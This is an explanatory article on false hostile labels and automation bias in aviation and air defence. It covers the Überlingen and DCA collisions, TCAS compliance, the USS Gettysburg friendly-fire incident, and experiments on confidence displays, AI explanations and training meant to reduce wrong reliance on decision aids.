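Another look is useful only if its result could change the decision, which it could here if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If pilots hold fire on all 68 flagged contacts, they let 19 hostile aircraft through, and if they fire on all 68, they hit 49 that aren't hostile. If they take an independent look and fire only after an "enemy" call, they make about seven mistakes, shooting at five aircraft that aren't hostile and letting two hostile ones through.

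If wrongly treating an aircraft as an enemy is nine times as bad as wrongly treating it as a friend, the same look can't change the decision, because even an "enemy" call leaves the probability that it is an enemy below the required 90%. A second "enemy" call would raise the probability to 97%, but only if the two looks were independent. Another glance from the same distance and angle probably wouldn't be independent, since anything that misled the pilot the first time would still be there. The pilot needs to get closer, see the aircraft from another side, or ask somebody who hasn't heard the label.

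A hostile aircraft may strike while a pilot waits to identify it, and this risk matters most in a heavy attack. With 200 hostile contacts in 1,000, the same system flags 190 hostile aircraft and 40 others. If pilots fire on all of them without looking, they make 40 mistakes. If they look first, they make 23 mistakes, plus any losses to hostile aircraft that strike during the wait. If a mistake and a loss count equally, looking first is better as long as fewer than about 10% of the hostile aircraft would strike in that time. If the look is biased, the limit falls to about 6%, because looking then prevents fewer mistakes.

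Waiting can also bring new evidence without any extra searching. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have given them some. A pilot can often make waiting safer, for instance by turning away to stay out of missile range while a controller checks the flight plans.

### When pilots put the instrument first

Civil pilots learn to obey certain alerts at once, sometimes against what they see or feel. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their distance, direction and height. A traffic advisory prompts pilots to look for another aircraft, but they should not manoeuvre because of it alone. A resolution advisory (RA) instructs them to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and they should begin to comply within five seconds.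 If both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate their instructions so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends.

The FAA's current guidance, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), places an RA above any air traffic controller's instruction. It lets a crew disregard an RA because they can see the other aircraft, but only with "definitive visual acquisition of the aircraft causing the RA". The crew must have "no doubt" that they are looking at the right aircraft and that it is not a collision hazard. The guidance is not legally binding.

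The British rule is stricter. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the command unless doing so would endanger their aircraft, and makes no exception for traffic they can see. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, notes that the European version also applies in clear weather.

Regulators distrust the view from the cockpit for several reasons. The aircraft the pilot sees may not be the one that caused the command. Pilots find it hard to judge another aircraft's height by eye, especially without a clear horizon. The other crew may be following their own command, so their aircraft may not stay on the path the pilot expects.

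On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. Homendy (2026) recounts in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller he had the airliner in sight, and the controller twice approved his request to keep clear of it by eye. The first exchange came two minutes before the collision, when the aircraft were about 6.5 nautical miles apart. Five airliners were approaching from the south.

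According to KTVZ, investigators concluded that the helicopter pilots had been looking at a different aircraft because of "expectation bias". The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, listed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation as part of the probable cause. The airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS, could not have given the crew a command just before the collision, because it does not issue avoidance commands below 1,000 feet and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

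Despite the rules, pilots often don't follow resolution advisories (RAs) properly. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* classed only 38% of RAs as followed, based on European radar data covering nine million flight hours. FlightGlobal reports that eight seconds after the first RA, pilots had not followed it in nearly 24% of cases and had flown in the opposite direction in 33%. Compliance improved markedly by 12 seconds, so many of these pilots were slow to respond. The study could not directly establish how much this reduced safety.

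Pilots themselves report far fewer failures. The *TCAS RA Survey* estimated that they don't follow about 11% of RAs. That figure may be low because pilots who responded late or too gently still remember obeying. The most common reason for not following a command, in 45% of these cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. People evidently don't always defer to automation, and many pilots seem to trust their eyes too much when they receive an RA.

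Under FAA guidance, crews respond to a "Pull up" alert from the terrain system before even an RA. TCAS also stops giving commands until ten seconds after the terrain alert ends. This order makes sense because another aircraft may turn away or miss, but terrain won't move. At night or in cloud, the crew may also have no view of the ground to weigh against the warning.

In cloud, pilots have to trust their instruments over their sense of balance. The inner ear detects the start of a turn when fluid moves in small canals. In a steady turn the fluid catches up with the canals within about 20 seconds, and the sensation of turning fades. When the pilot levels the wings, he or she feels a turn in the opposite direction, and a pilot who trusts that feeling may roll back into the original turn and lose height. Pilots therefore learn to fly by the attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's orientation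 relative to the horizon, and to compare it with other instruments in case it fails. Without a visible horizon the body can't reliably tell straight flight from a steady turn, so a pilot in cloud has no reliable observation to weigh against the instruments.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders, radar and TCAS data. Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet and approaching each other almost at right angles.

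| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | The commander says he has the other aircraft in sight | |
| 50 | TCAS gives a traffic advisory | TCAS gives a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
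| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports the descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. When the controller repeated his instruction, the pilots took it as further confirmation, though it came from the same person with the same incomplete information. He also told them that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left.

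Seeing the Boeing didn't help the other crew decide what to do. Its flashing lights were visible from about 20 kilometres, but there was no moonlight and nothing to judge its height against. The crews could see the danger only when it was too late to avoid it. The BFU concluded that neither crew could have estimated the other aircraft's path by eye well enough to choose a manoeuvre when the commands came.

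The controller was working alone at two workstations, trying to bring in another airliner, and the visual conflict alert on his radar display was unavailable. He noticed the conflict too late. His information was also out of date, because the Boeing's descent did not appear on his display until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS, by contrast, was getting data directly from the other aircraft's transponder. The BFU wrote that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

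The controller's instruction would have been safe if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, because the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both descended. TCAS coordinates the RAs it gives the two crews, so a crew that does the opposite of its RA also defeats the other crew's attempt to avoid a collision. Pilots therefore need to know in advance which source has priority, and TCAS is the better choice because it can direct both crews at once.

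The rules at the time were unclear. In 1997, the ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, had sent its members training objectives under which pilots should follow the RA in such a conflict, but other ICAO documents let pilots use their own judgement. The Tupolev's manual called an RA a recommendation but prohibited manoeuvres against it, and described the controller's instructions as one of the most important protections against collision. The BFU listed these contradictions among the causes. In November 2003, ICAO changed its rules to give RAs precedence over controllers' instructions, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

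### Why obeying a climb command differs from firing

Following a false climb command does little harm. For an airliner at cruising speed, the FAA suggests an initial pitch change of about two degrees. Even a 30-second climb at the usual 1,500 feet a minute gains no more than 750 feet, and the crew then returns to its assigned altitude. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb, obeying a command is worthwhile when the chance that it is real exceeds about 0.01%. Following the commands would therefore make sense even if 999 in 1,000 were false.

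The FAA advises crews to follow commands even when they seem unnecessary, because crews may not be able to tell in time whether a threat is real. But crews should do only what the command requires, because an excessive manoeuvre can injure people on board or bring the plane close to another aircraft.

A crew usually can't take back a missile launch. Holding fire can also lead to an irreversible loss if the aircraft is hostile, but a pilot who holds fire and survives the next ten seconds can use what they learned in that time to decide whether to fire.

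TCAS can measure the positions and speeds that determine whether two aircraft will come too close, but a threat warning system has to infer an aircraft's allegiance and its pilot's intentions to judge whether it is hostile. TCAS also depends on cooperation between pilots who both want to avoid a collision, while an enemy may deliberately imitate a friend.

A missile warning that prompts a pilot to turn hard and release flares is the military equivalent of a climb command. The pilot should usually obey it before checking whether it is correct. The warning should carry much less weight when the pilot decides whether to shoot at the aircraft that may have caused it.

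### Default rules for firing

A pilot or air defence crew can seldom estimate probabilities and losses during an engagement, so commanders set a default for unidentified contacts. In US joint doctrine, "weapons free" permits crews to fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" permits them to fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. "Weapons hold" permits them to fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

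The better default depends on how many contacts are hostile. Suppose 5% of non-hostile aircraft fail to show that they are friendly or neutral, and no hostile aircraft can pass as either. Suppose also that crews find positive evidence of hostility for 60% of hostile aircraft and wrongly find it for 0.5% of non-hostile aircraft.

| Default rule | Mistakes with 20 hostile contacts in 1,000 | Mistakes with 200 hostile contacts in 1,000 |
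|---|---|---|
| Fire unless shown friendly | 49 wrong shots, no enemies let through | 40 wrong shots, no enemies let through |
| Hold unless shown hostile | 5 wrong shots, 8 enemies let through | 4 wrong shots, 80 enemies let through |

If a wrong shot is as bad as letting an enemy through, holding fire is clearly better in the quieter case, and firing is better in the heavy attack. If a wrong shot is nine times as bad, holding fire is better in both. A default that permits firing could therefore suit a fleet facing a wave of missiles but not the same fleet two hours later, when its own aircraft are coming back to land.

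Under a rule of "fire unless shown friendly", a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is in danger even if it does nothing threatening. An airliner can't answer an encrypted military challenge, so it is in danger too, unless the crew deciding whether to fire knows about the civil traffic or commanders have closed the airspace.

USS Gettysburg was apparently operating under this kind of rule when it shot down an American F/A-18F in 2024. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that ships under attack that night had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". The ship's system automatically sends an encrypted challenge before launching a missile and blocks the launch if it receives a valid reply. Eyer says this safeguard failed because some replies got stuck in the ship's software.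 He relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy published its findings, but its investigation later confirmed that the IFF system sometimes left out Mode 5 replies.

A default of "hold unless shown hostile" offers less protection than it seems to, because crews keep the right to defend themselves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was following self-defence rules. A false label that shows a missile heading for the battery can lead a crew to fire under any default, so the criteria for self-defence need to be set as carefully as the default.

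### Requiring two identifications

A commander can also require two independent identifications before anyone fires. With two systems as accurate as the one in the example, this raises the chance that a flagged contact is hostile from 28% to 88%, but about two enemies escape instead of one. If a mistaken shot is nine times as bad as a missed enemy, the threshold for firing is 90%, so two sources may not be enough where enemies are rare.

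A second source supports a threat indication only if it could have contradicted it, so a controller repeating the label doesn't count. A pilot's look may not count either if the pilot already knows the label and the view is poor. Two missing friendly replies aren't two hostile identifications, because neither is positive evidence of an enemy.

Sources that look separate may also fail for the same reason. Eyer writes that three kinds of message could get stuck in the same program on Gettysburg: IFF replies, friendly aircraft's position reports over Link 16, and reports from operators who recognised aircraft by their radar signals. He says one operator did identify the jet by its radar and pressed a button to report it, but the report never got through. If this is right, the captain could have believed that several independent systems had failed to identify the jet as friendly, when one faulty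 program was blocking the evidence from all of them.

The commander who sets the criteria for "hostile" must also decide whether to require two sources. Always requiring two could be dangerous if only one sensor can detect a threat, such as a low-flying missile. A commander could reasonably require two sources for an aircraft that might be an airliner and accept one for a small, fast object close to the ship.

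### Whether to require visual identification

The case for always requiring a visual check is that a close look doesn't rely on the codes, libraries or data links that might have produced a false label. It is also one of the few ways to recognise a friendly aircraft whose electronics have failed, and it lets the pilot see what the aircraft is doing. The former fighter pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine about the Kuwait shootdown said that an aircraft without a working transponder would still have to show hostile intent before anyone fired, and that merely flying along doesn't count.

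The objection to this rule is that an enemy need not follow it. Suppose two fighters approach head-on at 250 metres a second each, and the enemy fires from 40 kilometres. A missile that averages 1,000 metres a second would reach the other fighter in 32 seconds, with the two aircraft still 24 kilometres apart. A pilot who had to wait for a recognisable view at 5 kilometres would never get one. An enemy who knew the rule could also plan to shoot before coming into sight.

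This objection is strong when the enemy is capable and the airspace has little friendly or civil traffic, but weak when enemies are rare or the contact can't threaten the fighter, like the slow Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994. One fighter can also approach to look while another stays back, ready to fire, though the first pilot still takes a risk.

Requiring visual identification doesn't guarantee a correct one, as the 1994 shootdown showed. A useful rule would have to specify what the pilot must see, such as a marking or a feature that no friendly type in the area has. It should also let commanders suspend the requirement when waiting is too dangerous.

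### Questions for the operator

Commanders can settle some matters before a mission, including the relative losses, the expected traffic and the known equipment faults. For the rest, an operator who has to decide whether to fire could work through these questions in order:

1. Is there a safe action to take now? If a turn, flares or a move out of range would reduce the danger, do that first.
2. How long is it until a hostile aircraft could do harm? That is the time available for checking, and it may be longer than it feels.
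3. What produced the hostile label? A measurement that matches an enemy type is evidence of an enemy. A missing reply is much weaker, especially if the IFF has been unreliable.
4. How many aircraft like this one are hostile, here and now? Consider its height, speed, route and origin, not just the general level of alert.
5. Which friendly or civil aircraft could this be? Check for returning flights, late departures and aircraft with known transponder faults.
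6. Does any second source have its own evidence? Ask what that person or system actually detected, and whether they already knew the label.
7. What has somebody seen that would rule out a friend? If the answer is nothing, don't count the look as confirmation. If somebody has clearly seen a friend, hold fire and find out why the label disagrees.
8. Is the remaining doubt small enough for a shot that can't be undone? If not, and there is still time, get a closer look or a different kind of evidence. If time has run out, compare the likely loss from firing with the likely loss from holding fire, within the rules in force.

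## Displays and training meant to prevent the error

Operators can find out what produced a label, or whether anyone else has actually seen the contact, only if the display gives that information and they are used to looking for it. Designers and trainers have tried to improve both the displays and the habit of checking them. A remedy works if people reject more wrong labels without rejecting more correct ones. If it makes them doubt every label equally, it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, as moving a warning system's threshold does.

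### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Soldiers on foot can carry a version of IFF in which a device on the rifle sends a laser signal to the person in the sights, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with aircraft, a missing reply doesn't prove that the person is an enemy. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three Canadian experiments on simulated versions of this device, including work by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009).

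The researchers needed to know the correct amount of reliance on the device to judge whether people relied on it too much or too little. Suppose half of the people a soldier meets are enemies and half are friends. Enemies never reply, and friends fail to reply a quarter of the time. Someone who doesn't reply then has an 80% chance of being an enemy, or odds of 4 to 1. If shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy, the soldier should fire unless the person's appearance is at least four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. If friends fail to reply half the time, the odds are only 2 to 1, and an appearance twice as likely for a friend should be enough to hold fire.

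The best readiness to fire therefore depends on how reliable the device is. The researchers worked out each participant's actual readiness from the shares of enemies and of friends they shot, and compared it with the best value.

Participants were poor at estimating the device's reliability from experience. When the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted and relied on the device about as much as they should have. Participants who believed the device was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not strongly linked. Bryant takes this to mean that belief affects reliance through trust, though correlations alone can't establish that causal order.

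Another experiment varied how people activated the device and how it gave feedback. These changes affected how much people said they trusted it, but generally not how much they relied on it. A designer who tests a new display only by asking users whether they trust it could therefore be misled about how much they will rely on it.

The third experiment, which Neyedli and colleagues published in 2011, compared ways of displaying the device's reliability. A graphic that dimmed and degraded as reliability fell helped participants tell friends from enemies. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined its identification and reliability than when it showed them separately. This is probably because people can't read a combined symbol without also seeing how reliable it is. An air defence screen could similarly fade a weakly supported "hostile" symbol instead of showing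 it in the same solid red as a certain one.

The correct figure also changes with the base rate. If only one person in ten is an enemy, someone who doesn't reply to the same device has a 31% chance of being an enemy rather than 80%. Commanders would have to update the figure for each place and period, and in a war they may not know the share of enemies.

These experiments also took place on computers. The Canadian project had money for a field test in its last year, but Bryant found no exercise that would have let the researchers measure soldiers' decisions.

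### Showing how confident the system is

An aid's overall reliability is an average, but the operator has to decide about one contact. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time in half of its cases and 65% in the other half. Suppose also that the operator, without help, is right 75% of the time in either half. If a display shows which cases are weaker, the operator can use their own judgement on those and follow the aid on the rest. They will then be right 85% of the time, compared with 80% if they always follow the aid.

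The display has to be accurate, however. If it shows high confidence in the weak cases and low confidence in the strong ones, the same strategy gives 70%, which is worse than either always following the aid or always ignoring it.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested a confidence display with pilots using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle in-flight icing. The display showed the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. Pilots with this display matched their trust to the aid's performance better than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

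A wrong response to ice is easier to correct than a wrong response to a hostile label, because the pilot may notice the aircraft flying badly and try something else. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pilots can use changing confidence levels, but weaker evidence that doing so would prevent a mistaken shot.

People also respond to confidence that they can't check. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, had 41 people look for targets with advice from an imperfect aid whose expertise ranged from novice to expert and whose confidence ranged from 25% to 75%. People were more willing to follow the expert aid when it was highly confident. That is sensible if the confidence is justified, but it also means that people will be more easily persuaded by an aid's mistakes when its confidence is high.

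Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested how military pilots respond to confident mistakes by a cockpit display. Fourteen pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience flew an F-16 simulator while directing four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Each mission contained five contacts, a mix of real targets and decoys. A cockpit tablet showed a score from 0 to 100% for each contact, which combined readings from several sensors. Participants had orders to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack.

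The experimenters made some of the scores wrong. All five were correct in one mission and wrong in another. In a third, the first three were correct and the last two wrong, and a fourth reversed this. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

Participants identified contacts less accurately in the two missions where the scores were wrong, either throughout or at first. They also followed the recommendations less often in those missions, so they had noticed a problem but did not fully make up for it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust averaged 2.4 in those two missions and 3.8 in the other two.

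Participants' trust depended mostly on whether the system's scores were right early in a mission. It did not change significantly when the scores switched between right and wrong partway through. This resembles anchoring, but on the system's early record instead of one early label. Two contacts at the end of a mission may have been too few to show a small change, though. The paper's table of missions also contradicts its text about which mission had which errors. The text is probably right, because if the table were correct, participants would have trusted a system that was always wrong about as much as one that was always right.

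The effect did not seem to carry over from one mission to the next. Less reassuringly, Kahn and colleagues mention that drivers who first used a capable automated system tended to trust other systems as much, including less capable ones. A pilot who moves from a good warning receiver to a poor one might do the same.

### Showing the evidence, its age and any faults

A display could also show the reasons for a label. Alongside a red symbol, the operator might see that the contact's speed fits a missile, that it gave no IFF reply, and that the last IFF attempt was 40 seconds ago. An operator who sees that a label depends mainly on a missing reply can give the label less weight and won't count the missing reply again as separate evidence, a mistake the Patriot crew probably made with the Tornado.

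The pilots in Scielzo and Lin's experiment could open the readings of individual sensors on the tablet and compare them with the combined score. They still did worse when the score was wrong. Every participant had this option, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced their mistakes.

Showing evidence separately can even make people less likely to correct errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a non-military experiment, compared one combined recommendation from an AI system with separate recommendations from each kind of data. Participants who saw the separate recommendations corrected fewer of the wrong ones. Perhaps they treated agreement between recommendations as independent confirmation, even when the same system had produced them all. If so, an air defence display that lists four signs of hostility could be more misleading than a single symbol, unless it also shows which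 signs come from the same sensor.

The case for displaying the age of data and equipment faults comes from accidents. On USS Gettysburg, a clear warning that the IFF was unreliable could have changed how the crew interpreted every contact that gave no reply that night.

Such a warning helps only with faults that the equipment can detect. The Tornado's cockpit did not warn its crew of every power failure that could disable the IFF. Fault warnings can also be false, and a crew that sees too many false ones may stop paying attention to them. The accidents alone can't show how much a warning would help, but researchers could test this quite easily by disabling a sensor in a simulator and comparing crews who had a warning with crews who didn't.

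### Judging before seeing the label

The most direct way to stop a label from influencing a judgement is to ask for the judgement first. The operator looks at the contact's height, speed and route, or at the aircraft itself, and says what it is before the label appears. The operator then has two separate pieces of evidence, and knows there is something to resolve if they disagree.

Researchers often ask people to make a judgment before showing them advice, so that they can measure the effect of the advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public used wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Each person judged ten aircraft. Except in a control condition, they then saw a recommendation, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and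 could change their answer. The recommendations could be right or wrong, and the AI's came with high or low confidence.

This design can show how often a wrong label leads people to change a correct answer. But everyone judges before seeing the label, so testing whether judging first protects people would require a second group that sees the label from the start.

A wrong suggestion can still sway people who have made their own judgment first. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a non-military study, participants chose an answer and then saw the AI's suggestion with one of several kinds of explanation. When a wrong suggestion disagreed with their choice, participants who had no experience with AI and read a text explanation switched to it 73.3% of the time.

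The method also takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on who is judging. An operator at a display who needed 15 seconds to assess a contact would use a quarter of the minute the Patriot crew had. If a pilot waited that long, two jets flying head-on at 250 metres a second each would come 7.5 kilometres closer.

For a pilot, the delay could be much longer. In the intercept described at the start, hiding a hostile label until the pilot could recognise the other aircraft would withhold it for up to 110 seconds, when the pilot might need it to turn away. It would be more practical to give the label to one pilot and tell another only where to look. A pilot who already knows the label could at least describe what is visible, such as "two tails, no markings", before naming a type. No experiments support either method here, but describing the aircraft first takes only a second or two.

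### Explanations from AI systems

AI classifiers can now give reasons for their recommendations in ordinary language. Designers hope that users will notice when a reason doesn't fit the evidence and reject the bad advice, but the recent experiments give little support for this.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations led participants to accept more of the correct advice but did not measurably change how often they corrected the wrong advice.

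| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice corrected | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The paper counts this as an improvement in appropriate reliance, because people benefited more from good advice. It also warns that explanations did not help participants tell good advice from bad, and the data suggest that they only made people a little more likely to agree with the advice. This is a poor result for false threat indications, since users still failed to correct about six in ten wrong recommendations.

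*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted. Participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, and some said the explanations made them more willing to act, but participants' decisions and confidence stayed much the same. The paper suggests that people found the explanations reassuring but did not examine them as evidence, much as almost any stated reason can make a request seem more acceptable.

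The form of an explanation and the user's background can matter more than whether there is an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, text explanations misled people without AI experience the most, while bar charts were the most misleading for people with AI experience, who switched to a wrong answer 59.0% of the time. With text, experienced users switched to a wrong answer 36.9% of the time and to a correct one 51.1% of the time, so even they accepted good advice only about 1.4 times as often as bad advice.

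None of these three experiments involved pilots or air defence crews, who have more training and much more to lose. A nurse who schedules shifts also has time to reconsider an explanation. A crew under time pressure would probably be less likely to examine one, so there is little reason to expect explanations to work better in combat.

Knowledge of AI seems to matter in friend-or-enemy tasks too. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction that covers what an AI classifier can do but not how it fails could therefore leave a crew more trusting than no introduction would.

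### Training people to question an assessment

Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, tested a 90-minute course for US Army officers. In its main exercise, an officer chooses an assessment that seems certain, imagines that a crystal ball has shown it to be wrong, and explains how that could be. The officer then imagines that the crystal ball has ruled out this explanation and has to find another, repeating the step until the list of explanations seems thorough.

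A Patriot crew could apply this to a track labelled as an incoming missile. If it isn't a missile, it might be an aircraft descending towards its base with a broken transponder. If that is wrong too, the computer might have matched a false echo to a real aircraft. The crew would then see that it has to rule out these possibilities before trusting the label, and could ask which of them it can check.

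The course also teaches officers to handle surprising evidence by first trying to explain it within their current assessment, then considering how believable the explanations are. If they need too many weak explanations, they change the assessment. This addresses the habit Adelman found among Patriot officers of explaining away the most recent evidence.

Twenty-nine officers took the course and eight others did unrelated exercises. Before and after, they all evaluated written assessments of a fictional invasion, then reconsidered them when given new information. Experts rated the quality of the officers' arguments. The researchers measured accuracy by how close each officer's rating of an assessment came to a retired general's.

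| Result after training | Trained officers | Untrained officers | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for each part of a problem | 2.3 | 1.6 | No |
| Quality of arguments, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | No |
| Arguments that were irrelevant or neutral | 25% | 39% | Yes |
| Accuracy on problem 12, out of 5 | 3.7 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Accuracy on problem 14, out of 5 | 4.3 | 3.6 | Yes |

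The training improved accuracy significantly on only two of eight problems. If it had no effect, chance alone would produce at least two significant differences about 6% of the time. The result is more convincing because the general had picked out problem 14, before the analysis, as the one most likely to benefit from questioning assumptions. But accuracy was measured against the general's own opinion, and the two experts' ratings agreed only moderately. The trained and untrained officers also came from different bases, so they may have differed in other ways.

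The course did not make officers less confident or cause them to overreact to new information, which is useful because a crew that doubted everything would be dangerous in a real attack. But the officers had about 40 minutes for a written test immediately after the course. A crew with one minute could not work through a crystal ball exercise, and Cohen and colleagues advise questioning an assessment only while time allows. The method seems better suited to the hour before a mission, when a crew can list the ways a friend might appear hostile that day.

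Adelman and colleagues taught Patriot teams to communicate better, but the training did not transfer to cases with conflicting information about unknown aircraft, where a false label is most likely to matter. Good communication can't help much if both people already have the same mistaken idea.

### Practising with wrong indications

Crews rarely see a wrong hostile label unless someone deliberately includes one in training. If one label in 100 is wrong, a crew that works through 50 labels in a realistic exercise has a 60% chance of seeing no wrong ones. It would need to work through about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Most crews therefore learn from ordinary practice that the label is always right.

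Instructors can put false indications into an exercise so that the crew practises noticing when an indication conflicts with other evidence, deciding what to check and telling a commander that the indication may be wrong. Afterwards the instructor can replay the contact and show what evidence was available. Skitka's experiments give some support for this approach, since training about automation bias was the only change she tested that reduced commission errors.

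If half the labels in an exercise are false, crews may learn to distrust a system that is usually right, so the instructor should also tell them the real error rate. The order of events probably matters too. If trust depends on a system's early performance, as it did in Scielzo and Lin's simulator, some exercises should begin with a false label and others with a long run of correct ones.

Instructors should also vary the briefing, because a crew that always meets the attack it was briefed to expect gets no practice at recognizing when a briefing is wrong. Bryant reports another experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. When the instructions described a general threat, participants were slightly more likely to mistake a friendly or neutral soldier for an enemy, though the effect was marginal.

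### Ranking the remedies

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence that it reduces errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telling users the aid's reliability, ideally within the symbol | Experiments on friend-or-enemy decisions that measured behaviour |
| 2 | Showing changing confidence | An experiment with pilots, on icing |
| 3 | Training about automation bias | An experiment with students |
| 4 | Critical-thinking training | A small test on officers, with gains on some problems |
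| 5 | Practising with wrong indications | Indirect support from the training on automation bias |
| 6 | Showing the age of evidence and failed sensors | Reasoning from accidents |
| 7 | Judging before seeing the label | Reasoning about independence, without a direct comparison |
| 8 | Explanations from AI systems | Recent experiments that found no clear help with wrong advice |

The order of the top two is debatable. Confidence displays have been tested on pilots, and they address the particular case instead of the average. Reliability information ranks higher here because its experiments involved the relevant decision, whether to shoot at someone who may be a friend. Explanations rank last because the results are discouraging, although they are the most recently studied. Fault warnings have been studied much less but could easily turn out to be more useful.

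Organisations have often adopted remedies, such as the Navy's 15 training initiatives after the Gettysburg shootdown, without publishing a test of whether they work. Support for two-source rules also comes mainly from calculation. The Army did test its critical-thinking course, but it then added this and similar methods to a required course for staff officers based on limited evidence. That evidence included students' own estimate that an experimental class had increased their expertise by 20%.

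In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles because the controls on its automated steering might not prevent misuse. It sent out a software update with more prominent alerts and a way to suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came with no training, that drivers could easily ignore the instructions, and that its effect was still unclear when US regulators opened a new investigation in April 2024. They recommend minimum standards for what users must understand about a system before they operate it. An air force or navy could measure the effect of a change to its displays or training by giving crews a few false labels in a simulator before and after the change.
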